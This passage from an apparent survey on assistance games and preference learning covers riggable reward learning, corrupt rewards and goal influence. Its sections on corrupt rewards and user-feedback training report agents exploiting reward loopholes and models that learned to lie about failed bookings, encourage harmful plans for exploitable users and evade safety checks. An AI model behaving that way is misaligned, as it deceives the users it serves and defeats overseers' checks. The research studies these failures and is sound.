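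The human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods, but the human has to follow a particular procedure that no ordinary user would. The theorem shows that two players could learn to cooperate this way, but it doesn't show how well the assistant would do with a real person.

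No efficient algorithm can guarantee an α above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Suppose the owner has three flags and the robot has 50 routines, each of which suits some of her goals. Choosing the three routines that together suit the most goals is a classic hard problem, and the limit on α comes from that problem. Some games are much easier, including the one with two flags and two goals.

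The guarantees also require the sequence of goals to be fixed before the first round. If an opponent can choose each goal after seeing how the players have behaved so far, the players can keep doing worse than a fixed pair of policies would have done. Suppose there are three goals and two flags. Whatever the players do, there is always a goal that they get right at most half the time, and the opponent picks it. A fixed pair of policies that ignored the rarest goal would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. The players therefore average at least a sixth of a point less per round than that pair, however long they play.

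With α = 1 − 1/e, the same argument gives a lasting loss only if there are at least five goals and one fewer flag than goals. The argument also assumes the worst case, in which the owner chooses wishes to confuse the robot. Owners don't usually do this, even when their wishes depend on what the robot did the day before.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also avoid inferring the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to increase the human's influence over what happens next. This influence, called effective empowerment, is the mutual information between her current action and a future state, summed over time with discounting. The mutual information measures how much knowing her action helps to predict the future state.

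Suppose the owner tries the garden gate half the time and otherwise turns back. If the gate is locked, she ends up outside either way, so her action gives no information about where she will be. If the robot unlocks it, her action determines whether she ends up inside or outside, so it gives 1 bit of information. The robot can calculate this without knowing why she wants to go in.

To estimate this in large environments, the method learns to predict future states both with and without the human's action as an input. The assistant earns more reward when including the action improves the prediction more.

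Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the human's average reward if she is Boltzmann-rational, looks far enough ahead and can reach every state. The average is over goals spread evenly across all possible states, so the bound guarantees little for a human with one particular goal.

They tested the method in a grid where the assistant moves obstacles out of a human's way, and in Overcooked, a cooking game. In the grid, an earlier empowerment method learned faster with two obstacles but did worse than random actions with more, while the new method still worked with ten. These are the average scores for three Overcooked kitchens:

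| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests where all the humans were simulated, the new method did best in all three kitchens. The assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random in one kitchen and much worse in another. Because that assistant was a weak baseline, the results do not show that inferring goals is a mistake.

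The method cannot help with goals that reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places. Similarly, an owner might want a fence that stops everyone, including her, from crossing the lawn. An assistant that maximises her influence would have a reason not to build it.

Measuring what she actually does has a less obvious problem. If she always takes the path, her action carries no information, so the robot gains nothing by clearing leaves from it for her. The method suits an assistant that serves many people with different aims better than one that serves a single person with settled habits.

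### Why interest declined

In the mid-2010s, many alignment researchers expected to learn human values by applying IRL to large records of behaviour. Assistance games were meant to fix some of the problems with that plan. Language models then changed what seemed practical, and by 2022 the usual approach was RLHF. In RLHF, the human doesn't act alongside the system, and the system doesn't explicitly represent uncertainty about what she wants.

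One explanation for the decline is that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated tasks. Even Chan and colleagues' bandit game requires the robot to maintain a belief about the human's beliefs, which standard POMDP solvers handle badly. AssistanceZero weakens this explanation because it handles a vast number of goals and helps real people. But it fixes the human's policy in training, so the simulated human does not learn to teach the assistant. It also needs a simulator that can score every action against the true goal.

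A harsher explanation is that the theory produced few useful ideas. The recent proofs are some evidence against this, because they show when one round of reasoning is enough and how well any efficient pair of learners can be guaranteed to do. So far, though, they apply only to small games or to people who follow a prescribed algorithm. Assistance games are most promising for tasks where success is easy to check and people's behaviour is easy to record. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest programming as one such task, with the goal defined by tests that the finished code has to pass.

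## When the AI can influence the feedback or the goals

A robot that acts while it learns can affect what people tell it, and even what they want. For example, before a delivery to a household of two, Ann and Ben, the parcel robot may ask one of them which goal to follow and adopt the answer. It knows Ann will answer S and Ben will answer L. If it asks Ann, it crosses the lawn and scores −2 under goal S. If it asks Ben, it takes the path and scores −5 under goal L. A robot that maximises its score under whichever goal it ends up with will always ask Ann, because −2 is better than −5. If the household's real goal is L, this loses 3 on every trip.

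Bayes' rule would prevent this mistake because it treats an answer as evidence about the goal instead of letting it settle the goal. If Ann says S whatever the household wants, her answer has probability 1 under both goals, so the probability of S stays at one half and the robot gains nothing by asking her.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define a learning process as a rule that takes the agent's complete history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each reward function. They want such a process to have two properties:

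- It is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
- It is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

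where h is the history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Whether the rule "adopt the answer" has these properties depends on what the robot believes before it asks:

| Robot's belief about the answers | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Ann will say S and Ben will say L | Yes | Yes |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | No | Yes |
| Both will give the same answer, S or L | No | No |

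The household example, in the first row, violates both properties. In the second row, the robot has an even chance of hearing S whomever it asks, so it cannot shift the average. But if Ann would say S and Ben would say L, the goal still depends on whom the robot asks, so nothing about the household determines the goal before the robot asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour. The matching process can be strange, though. For the second row, it sets the goal to "1.5 times S minus half of L" when both people would say S.

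An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has a half chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

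A riggable process can also lead an agent to act against every goal it is considering. Suppose Ann is upstairs, and asking her takes a minute. Until the robot has asked someone, it gives both goals equal weight, so each route scores −5. Asking Ann and then crossing the lawn scores −3 under S, so the robot goes upstairs to ask her even though it already knows what she will say. Crossing the lawn without asking would score 1 point higher under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never acts this way, and that with any riggable process it would do so under some relabelling of the rewards.

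The researchers also trained simple agents in a small grid. An agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | True score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother to hear a known answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
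| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the banker's reward | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The repair makes the goal depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy, here walking straight to the mother. The parcel robot could be told to follow the goal its owner would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the robot on. It could still forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what she would have written. Working that out may be hard. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making it uninfluenceable means settling a great deal in advance.

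An assistance game is uninfluenceable by construction, because the human's goal is fixed before play begins and the assistant only gathers evidence about it. This protection depends on the assistant's model of human choice being right. Suppose the robot pushes a bin into the path, forcing the owner to cross the lawn, but its learning rule still assumes the path was open. With β = 1, her crossing raises the probability the robot assigns to S from 0.5 to 0.953. The robot's estimate of the expected return of the lawn route then rises from −5 to −2.28, a gain of about 2.7 per delivery.

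A designer can test for this before deployment. For each action the robot might take, she simulates the feedback that would follow and averages the resulting beliefs. If the process is uninfluenceable, the average equals the belief the robot started with. Here the bin moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.953 with certainty, so the designer knows the learning rule is wrong.

### When the score itself is corrupt

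The feedback can also be wrong in particular situations, and a robot that maximises it will seek those situations out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that was supposed to win a boat race. It found a lagoon where it could hit the same targets repeatedly, and it got a high score while losing every race.

They model this as a corrupt-reward MDP, which adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In state s, the agent observes

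observed reward = C(s, true reward)

and its regret is measured by the true reward. Suppose the parcel robot has a camera that checks for damage to the grass, but on the lawn, clippings cover the lens. The camera reports −2 for the lawn and −5 for the path. These readings fit goal S with a working camera and goal L with a faulty one. Crossing the lawn again would produce the same reading.

Without restrictions on the corruption, no agent can do well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every true reward function R, some corruption function makes 1 − R produce the same observed rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically under both reward functions, and any behavior that earns more under one earns correspondingly less under the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

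The paper also considers environments in which some states are known to be safe, only a few others are corrupt, good states are common and the agent can never get stuck. Even under these modest restrictions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost all the true reward it could have earned, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With ten risky states, the average regret per step can approach 0.9 when the highest reward is 1.

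In standard reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so no other reading can contradict a falsely high one. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn a state's reward from other states. Suppose the camera can see the lawn from the path and from the gate, and both readings are −8. If at most one of the lawn, path and gate corrupts its readings, at least one of these two is correct, so the lawn's true reward must be −8.

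Let q be the largest number of places that could be corrupt. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. Its average regret per step then falls to zero over time. More than 2q places are enough because most of the readings must be correct. For example, if q is 1, three places are enough, but two could leave a tie.

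Demonstrations, stories about what people value and occasional careful evaluations can all provide feedback of this kind. The theorem covers faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. It doesn't cover an evaluator with a fixed blind spot, who gives the same wrong answer wherever the agent is, so a majority vote would confirm the error.

When no second viewpoint is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest weakening the optimisation by having the agent choose at random among the states with high readings. If 2 of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one 2% of the time, whereas an agent that always seeks the highest reading may go straight to a corrupt state. This helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

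### When an optimal assistant withholds information

An assistant may also have reasons to limit what the human sees, even if it fully shares her goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her strictly more information. Strictly more information means that she could reproduce the less informative observation from the more informative one by adding noise or leaving things out, but not the reverse.

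Lang and colleagues showed that standard RLHF can train an agent to hide error messages. Sharing the human's goal removes the incentive to do this. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software was installed and loses 2 if it was not. Without a log, she does best by not running it, for a return of 0. An optimal assistant switches the log on, which raises the average return to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant knows nothing the human does not, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

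The first incentive to interfere arises when the robot knows something its owner doesn't. Suppose the owner is picking a route from a list on her phone. The robot knows that two of the routes are flooded, but it can only remove routes from the list, so its best policy is to remove those two. Each removal hides something from her, yet if she knows the robot's policy, she learns more from the short list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. The robot would not need to hide anything if it could send messages that took no time or effort and that she was sure to understand. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

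The second incentive is to learn what the human wants. Suppose the owner must choose between two paved routes that take 5 and 5.5 minutes. She picks the quicker one under either goal, so her choice tells the robot nothing about which goal she has. If the robot falsely labels the slower route as a 2-minute lawn crossing, she will pick that route under goal S and the other under goal L. If the two goals are equally likely, this loses her a quarter of a minute on average, but it raises the expected return of the robot's next delivery by 1.5.

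Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies requires either interference of this kind or a human who sometimes makes a worse choice to send a signal. Neither is necessary if both players can communicate freely, which is a good reason for designers to let the assistant ask questions. The paper avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. An owner who trusted the label would not know the policy and would end up with a false belief.

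The third incentive comes from human error. Suppose one of two routes is quicker by either 1 minute or 7, and both are equally likely. An owner with β = 1 who sees the exact times picks the quicker route 73% of the time when the difference is 1 minute and 99.9% of the time when it is 7. She saves an average of 3.86 minutes compared with always taking the slower route. If the robot tells her only which route is quicker, she expects to save 4 minutes by taking it, so she picks it 98% of the time and saves 3.93 minutes on average.

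The gain is tiny and depends on people making mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. But it shows that a model that exaggerates human error can give an assistant a reason to withhold information. In simulations, an assistant could hide some of five products from a shopper before she chose one. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which amounted to choosing for her. With a more reliable shopper, hiding products helped only if the assistant had information of its own, and hiding too many wasted useful information that only the shopper had.

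### Goals that the AI system can change

Most interaction models assume that the goal stays the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees hold when the goal changes, but only if it changes on a schedule fixed in advance. An assistant's behaviour can also change what a person wants, and then it is unclear which goal the assistant should serve.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding the person's state of mind, θ, to an MDP. It includes anything that affects how she judges events, such as her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The transition probabilities become

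T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person along with the world. Each θ has its own reward function.

Suppose the owner starts with goal L, but after one crossing she gets used to the tyre marks and has goal S from then on. Without the robot, she would carry her parcels along the path, which also returns −5, and keep goal L. Over ten deliveries, a robot that always crosses the lawn returns −8 once and −2 nine times, or −26 in total, judged by the goal she has at each moment. Keeping to the path returns −50. Judged by her original goal throughout, crossing returns −80. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose:

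| Objective | Goal that judges each delivery | Robot's route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one she has at the time | Lawn | Rewards the robot for making her easier to please |
| Final | The one she ends up with | Lawn | Ignores what she wanted before the robot changed her |
| Initial | The one she starts with | Path | Can hold her to a goal she has given up |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the robot | Path | Gives no credit for improving on how her goals would have developed |
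| Constrained real-time | The current one, if the robot leaves the development of her goals unchanged | Path | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Path | Ignores later benefits and harms |
| Privileged | One that the designer selects | Depends on the goal selected | Requires knowing which goal is right |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every goal she could have, each of which must rate the robot at least as good as no robot | Path | May permit only doing nothing |

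Under the real-time objective, the better route depends on how far ahead the robot plans. The path is better for one delivery, the routes tie at −10 for two, and crossing is better by 3 for three. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a broad class of two-goal problems, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it permanently raises the average reward above what the system could achieve without it. The final objective favours crossing even for a single delivery, because she will judge it afterwards with goal S.

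A shorter horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible or not worth the effort, but it can encourage others. For example, clickbait raises a reader's engagement immediately but damages her trust later, so a recommendation system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, whereas one with a longer horizon may not.

An assistant that sticks to a person's initial goal can also end up influencing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial goal would urge him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, however unhappy he became. With the same objective, the parcel robot would stay on the path even after the owner had decided for herself that she no longer cared about the grass.

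Under the natural-shifts objective, the robot would follow that change of mind, because it would have happened without the robot. But suppose the robot could show her that the grass recovers overnight. Under the constrained objective, it could not do so if this would change her goal. Under natural shifts, it could tell her, but it would still have to act on the goal she would have had if she had never found out.

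Unambiguous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence as long as the result is not worse than having no robot under any possible goal. The 2.5-minute gravel track passes this test, because it is better than −5 under both goals. Always crossing the lawn fails under goal L. But the test also allows a robot to cross the lawn on up to 45% of deliveries and take the track on the rest, since this is slightly better than having no robot even under goal L. The objective excludes a passing policy only if another passing policy is at least as good under every goal and better under at least one. It doesn't exclude this mixture, which does better than the track alone under goal S, so the designer still has to choose between the two.

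More data would not remove this difficulty, because the analysis already assumes that the designer knows every possible goal and how each action changes it. Adding the goal to the state does not help either, since she still has to decide which goal to use when evaluating the robot's actions. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe manipulation or a welcome change in a person's goals, so the decision requires a moral judgement. The objectives that compare the robot with inaction also require a clear description of what would have happened without it. That is easy to give for a parcel robot, but much harder for a chatbot that someone has consulted every day for years.

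### Evidence from training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training can lead language models to influence users in harmful ways. They trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Although the models had already received safety training, within a few rounds they learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views when this earned better ratings.

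The model learned to exploit users even when only a few were easy to exploit. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The objective rewards this because treating the two groups differently earns more approval than treating them alike.

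The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model then switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little or not at all after the harmful training. Adding safety data improved these scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

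These experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback. They do not show how common such weaknesses are among real users, because other language models played the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Trained models have also misled real evaluators, though in settings with lower stakes. The 2026 experiment on models' beliefs about their graders supports part of the explanation, but it involved no users.

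Targeted behaviour is easy to miss in a random check. Suppose a company's robots serve 100 houses, and the owners of two of them rate deliveries only by speed. If the robots learn to cross the lawn at only those two houses, an inspection of 20 houses chosen at random will miss both 64% of the time. A better check is to give a robot the same delivery several times and change only the information it has about the customer. If it takes the path for one customer but crosses the lawn for another who wants the same thing and rates less carefully, it has learned which customers' ratings it can exploit.

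## What the training of language models assumes

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences also choose an interaction model, usually a very simple one. The language model writes two replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes this as a contextual bandit, an MDP that ends after one action.

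| Part of the model | In preference training | For the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, with any earlier conversation | "Deliver this parcel" |
| Action | The whole reply | A route |
| Transition | None, because the episode ends | None |
| Reward | r(x, y), a score for reply y to prompt x | The route's return |
| Human | One rater with a fixed goal | One owner comparing routes |

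The usual choice model is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, still describe this kind of single-turn training as widely adopted.

### What the comparisons reveal

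The formula uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt. Adding the same number to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This doesn't matter if the language model only has to find the best reply to a given prompt.

The constant can do harm when one reply leads to the next prompt. Suppose the robot may first ask, "Do you mind if I cross the grass?" The owner's answer becomes a new prompt with its own constant. The comparisons fit a constant of +10 for that prompt as well as −10, but if a developer adds up the learned rewards over both turns, +10 makes asking look excellent and −10 makes it look terrible. Unlike the terms that potential shaping adds, these constants do not cancel in the sum.

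### Many raters treated as one

The formula describes one rater, but the comparisons usually come from many. Suppose 60% of raters hold goal S and 40% hold goal L, all with β = 1. The pooled probability of preferring the lawn is

0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.0474 = 0.5905

A learner that assumes a single rater infers that the lawn's return is higher by ln(0.5905/0.4095), or 0.37. The raters' average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. Each rater has a gap of either 3 or −3, so neither figure is right for any individual rater.

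Here the learner gets the size of the gap wrong but still picks the route with the higher average return. It would pick the wrong route if the second group put a penalty of 12 on the lawn instead of 6. The lawn would still win 57% of comparisons, but the path's average return would be 1.8 higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include the rater's identity, instructions and typical mistakes. They prove that if every pair of options comes up equally often, the learned reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another.

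Borda count can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose raters never make mistakes, and the developer adds a 7-minute detour to the comparisons:

| | Lawn | Path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under S (60% of raters) | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Return under L (40% of raters) | −8 | −5 | −7 |
| Average return | −4.4 | −5 | −7 |
| Average chance of beating another route | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

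Without the detour, the lawn wins because it beats the path 60% of the time. Adding the detour makes the path win, because everyone prefers the path to the detour. This happens even though the average return of either the lawn or the path hasn't changed.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the S raters all claimed to prefer the detour to the path, the path's score would fall to 0.4 and the lawn would win again.

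The learned reward ranks the options by average return if the raters' disagreements affect every option in the same way. That condition fails here because the raters disagree about the lawn but not about the path. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that sees only such comparisons can always recover this ranking, even with unlimited data. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the few who need it lose far more from the omission than the others gain.

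Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed two standards, although the learner had no labels for them.

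They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when replies were compared by average score, but only 13.4% of the time when they were compared by a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was about 2 percentage points below the standard model's. The test covered only reward models, so it does not show how a chatbot trained with these scores would behave.

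A developer who records which rater gave each answer can run a simpler check by asking the same person the same question twice, some time apart. The two answers would match 91% of the time in the 60–40 example, but only 52% of the time if all raters shared one goal with a gap of 0.37.

### Why a question looks like a bad reply

A one-step model also leaves out what happens after the reply. Suppose the robot's customers have the same mix of goals as its raters. The robot can choose a route immediately or spend half a minute asking about the grass. An undelivered parcel again carries a penalty of 7.

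| Reply | Under S | Under L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lawn | −2 | −8 | −4.4 |
| Take the path | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Ask, judged as a reply on its own | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Ask, judged with the delivery that follows | −2.5 | −5.5 | −3.7 |

Asking a clarifying question is the best reply on average, but a rater who judges the question on its own sees only a delay and no parcel. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues note that raters can hardly tell whether a clarifying question is better than a direct answer without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that RLHF discourages such questions, which they consider a drawback.

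Even a rater who imagines the rest of the conversation perfectly would not rank the question first. She knows her own goal, so the question is always half a minute worse for her than her preferred route. The question ranks first only in the pooled data, where raters prefer it to the lawn 60% of the time and to the path 71% of the time. If every comparison came from one rater, the robot would learn her favourite route and never ask.

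The rater also misses consequences that appear after she has answered. If she compares two programs today and a bug appears in one of them next month, her answer contains no information about the bug unless she foresaw it.

### Direct preference optimisation and single tokens

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the language model before this stage of training. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

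π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer can put the rest of the expression into that formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method still assumes a single rater, a single step and preferences between whole replies.

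Pooling therefore causes the same problem. Suppose the reference model picks each route half the time. With τ = 1, DPO trains a robot that crosses the lawn 59% of the time, which matches the raters' answers. With τ = 0.1, the robot crosses it 97% of the time, although 40% of the raters want the path.

A developer can also treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. The state is then the prompt plus the reply so far, and each action adds a token. Comparisons of complete replies become comparisons of full trajectories and leave the same ambiguity about the reward. For example, potential shaping could move 1 unit of reward from the tokens "lawn" and "path" to the token "take" before them without changing the comparisons or the best reply.

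This reading helps explain how training can give credit to parts of a reply, but it does not add a second turn. The language model controls every transition, whereas in a conversation the user writes some of the text. As long as the episode ends with the reply, training still doesn't reward a question to the user for the answer it would bring.

### Comparing whole conversations

The most direct fix is to let raters compare complete conversations that start from the same prompt. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with a high price, which looks bad on its own but may be part of a good strategy.

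They also drop the Bradley-Terry formula, because pooled preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three conversations A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Their algorithm instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, and they prove that it converges to such a policy in small problems with a penalty for leaving the reference model.

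To test a version for neural networks, they trained a small language model to teach a simulated student, using preferences based on written principles of effective learning. Training on whole conversations clearly beat single-turn training, and learning directly from preferences beat fitting a reward model to them first. In a second test, in which a car dealer tries to get a high price, training on preferences between conversations worked as well as training on the actual prices. Both tests used simulated partners, so they show that the method can plan ahead but not whether real students would learn more.

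Comparing whole conversations also has practical drawbacks. A rater has to read more before giving each answer, and one answer about a ten-turn conversation contains little information about which turn mattered.

### Simulating the user

Another approach scores each reply by what would probably follow. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the reward for a reply as the expected score of the whole conversation, averaged over simulated continuations:

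reward(reply) = E[score(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)]

A language model simulates a user whose goal is hidden from the assistant. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and another language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged with the user. The simulation covers only the next few turns to limit computation.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The table compares one trained version with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The document score measures overlap with the simulated user's target text.

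| | Document score | Code that passes its tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on simulated continuations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the new training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

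These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the one-step assumption, because the other models had no comparable extra training. Wu and colleagues came closer in a further experiment on the document task, where they kept the same components in the score but varied how many turns ahead they simulated. Simulating one to three turns ahead led to better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement than scoring only the immediate reply.

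The simulated user is itself a human choice model, so it can be wrong. Suh and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same small assistant against different simulated users. One was a language model with instructions to play a user. Another was a language model that they had first trained on what real users wrote in a large collection of chatbot conversations. In a writing study, 283 people then compared pairs of assistants over at least five turns:

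| Comparison | First assistant preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with realistic user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with realistic user, against role-played | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but brought no detectable benefit to real people. Using a larger language model for the role-play did not help significantly either, probably because the larger model wrote more fluently without behaving more like a person. Larger versions of the realistic user did train better assistants. The role-played users also almost never ended a conversation, which real users do all the time.

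The same study compared multi-turn with single-turn training, using the same judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the single-turn assistant beat every assistant trained with role-played users, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the realistic user, winning 49.3%. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the realistic user scored higher than the single-turn assistant with all five simulated users, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

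A wrong model of later turns can therefore be worse than having no model of them. The benchmark favours single-turn training because it covers only the next reply, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a good question. But the small differences in simulated conversations also suggest that planning ahead helps little with many ordinary requests, at least for assistants of this size.

### Language-model versions of assistance games

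The methods so far train an assistant to behave better over several turns, but the assistant does not keep an explicit belief about the user's goal. A language model can help supply one. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used GPT-3 as the human choice model for speech. Their program works out a plan for each possible goal, picks the steps worth mentioning, and uses GPT-3 to estimate how likely the instruction would be under that plan. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

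For example, if "watch the grass" has a probability of 0.02 under L and 0.001 under S, hearing it raises the probability of L from 0.5 to 0.95. In a grid world with four possible goals, the program's conclusions correlated at 0.96 with those of people who saw the same actions and instructions. This shows that, when the list of goals is short and complete, the program interprets instructions much as people do.

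In open conversation, nobody can write that list in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes open-universe assistance games, which replace the single fixed goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. In this game, the parcel robot could add the goal "keep away from the guest asleep on the grass", which a robot limited to S and L can never infer.

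Exact inference is impossible here, so the method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. One version ranks the sets by a tournament, in which the language model picks the more likely of two sets given the conversation. Each contest adds two win points to the winner and two loss points to the loser, and a set's score is its win points divided by its total points. A set that wins three contests and loses one scores 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with high, stable scores and can ask about the others.

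Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the tournament picked it every time, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to propose the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as when it answered the questions directly. The hard part is therefore thinking of the right goal, because more careful probabilities don't help if that goal is not among the candidates.

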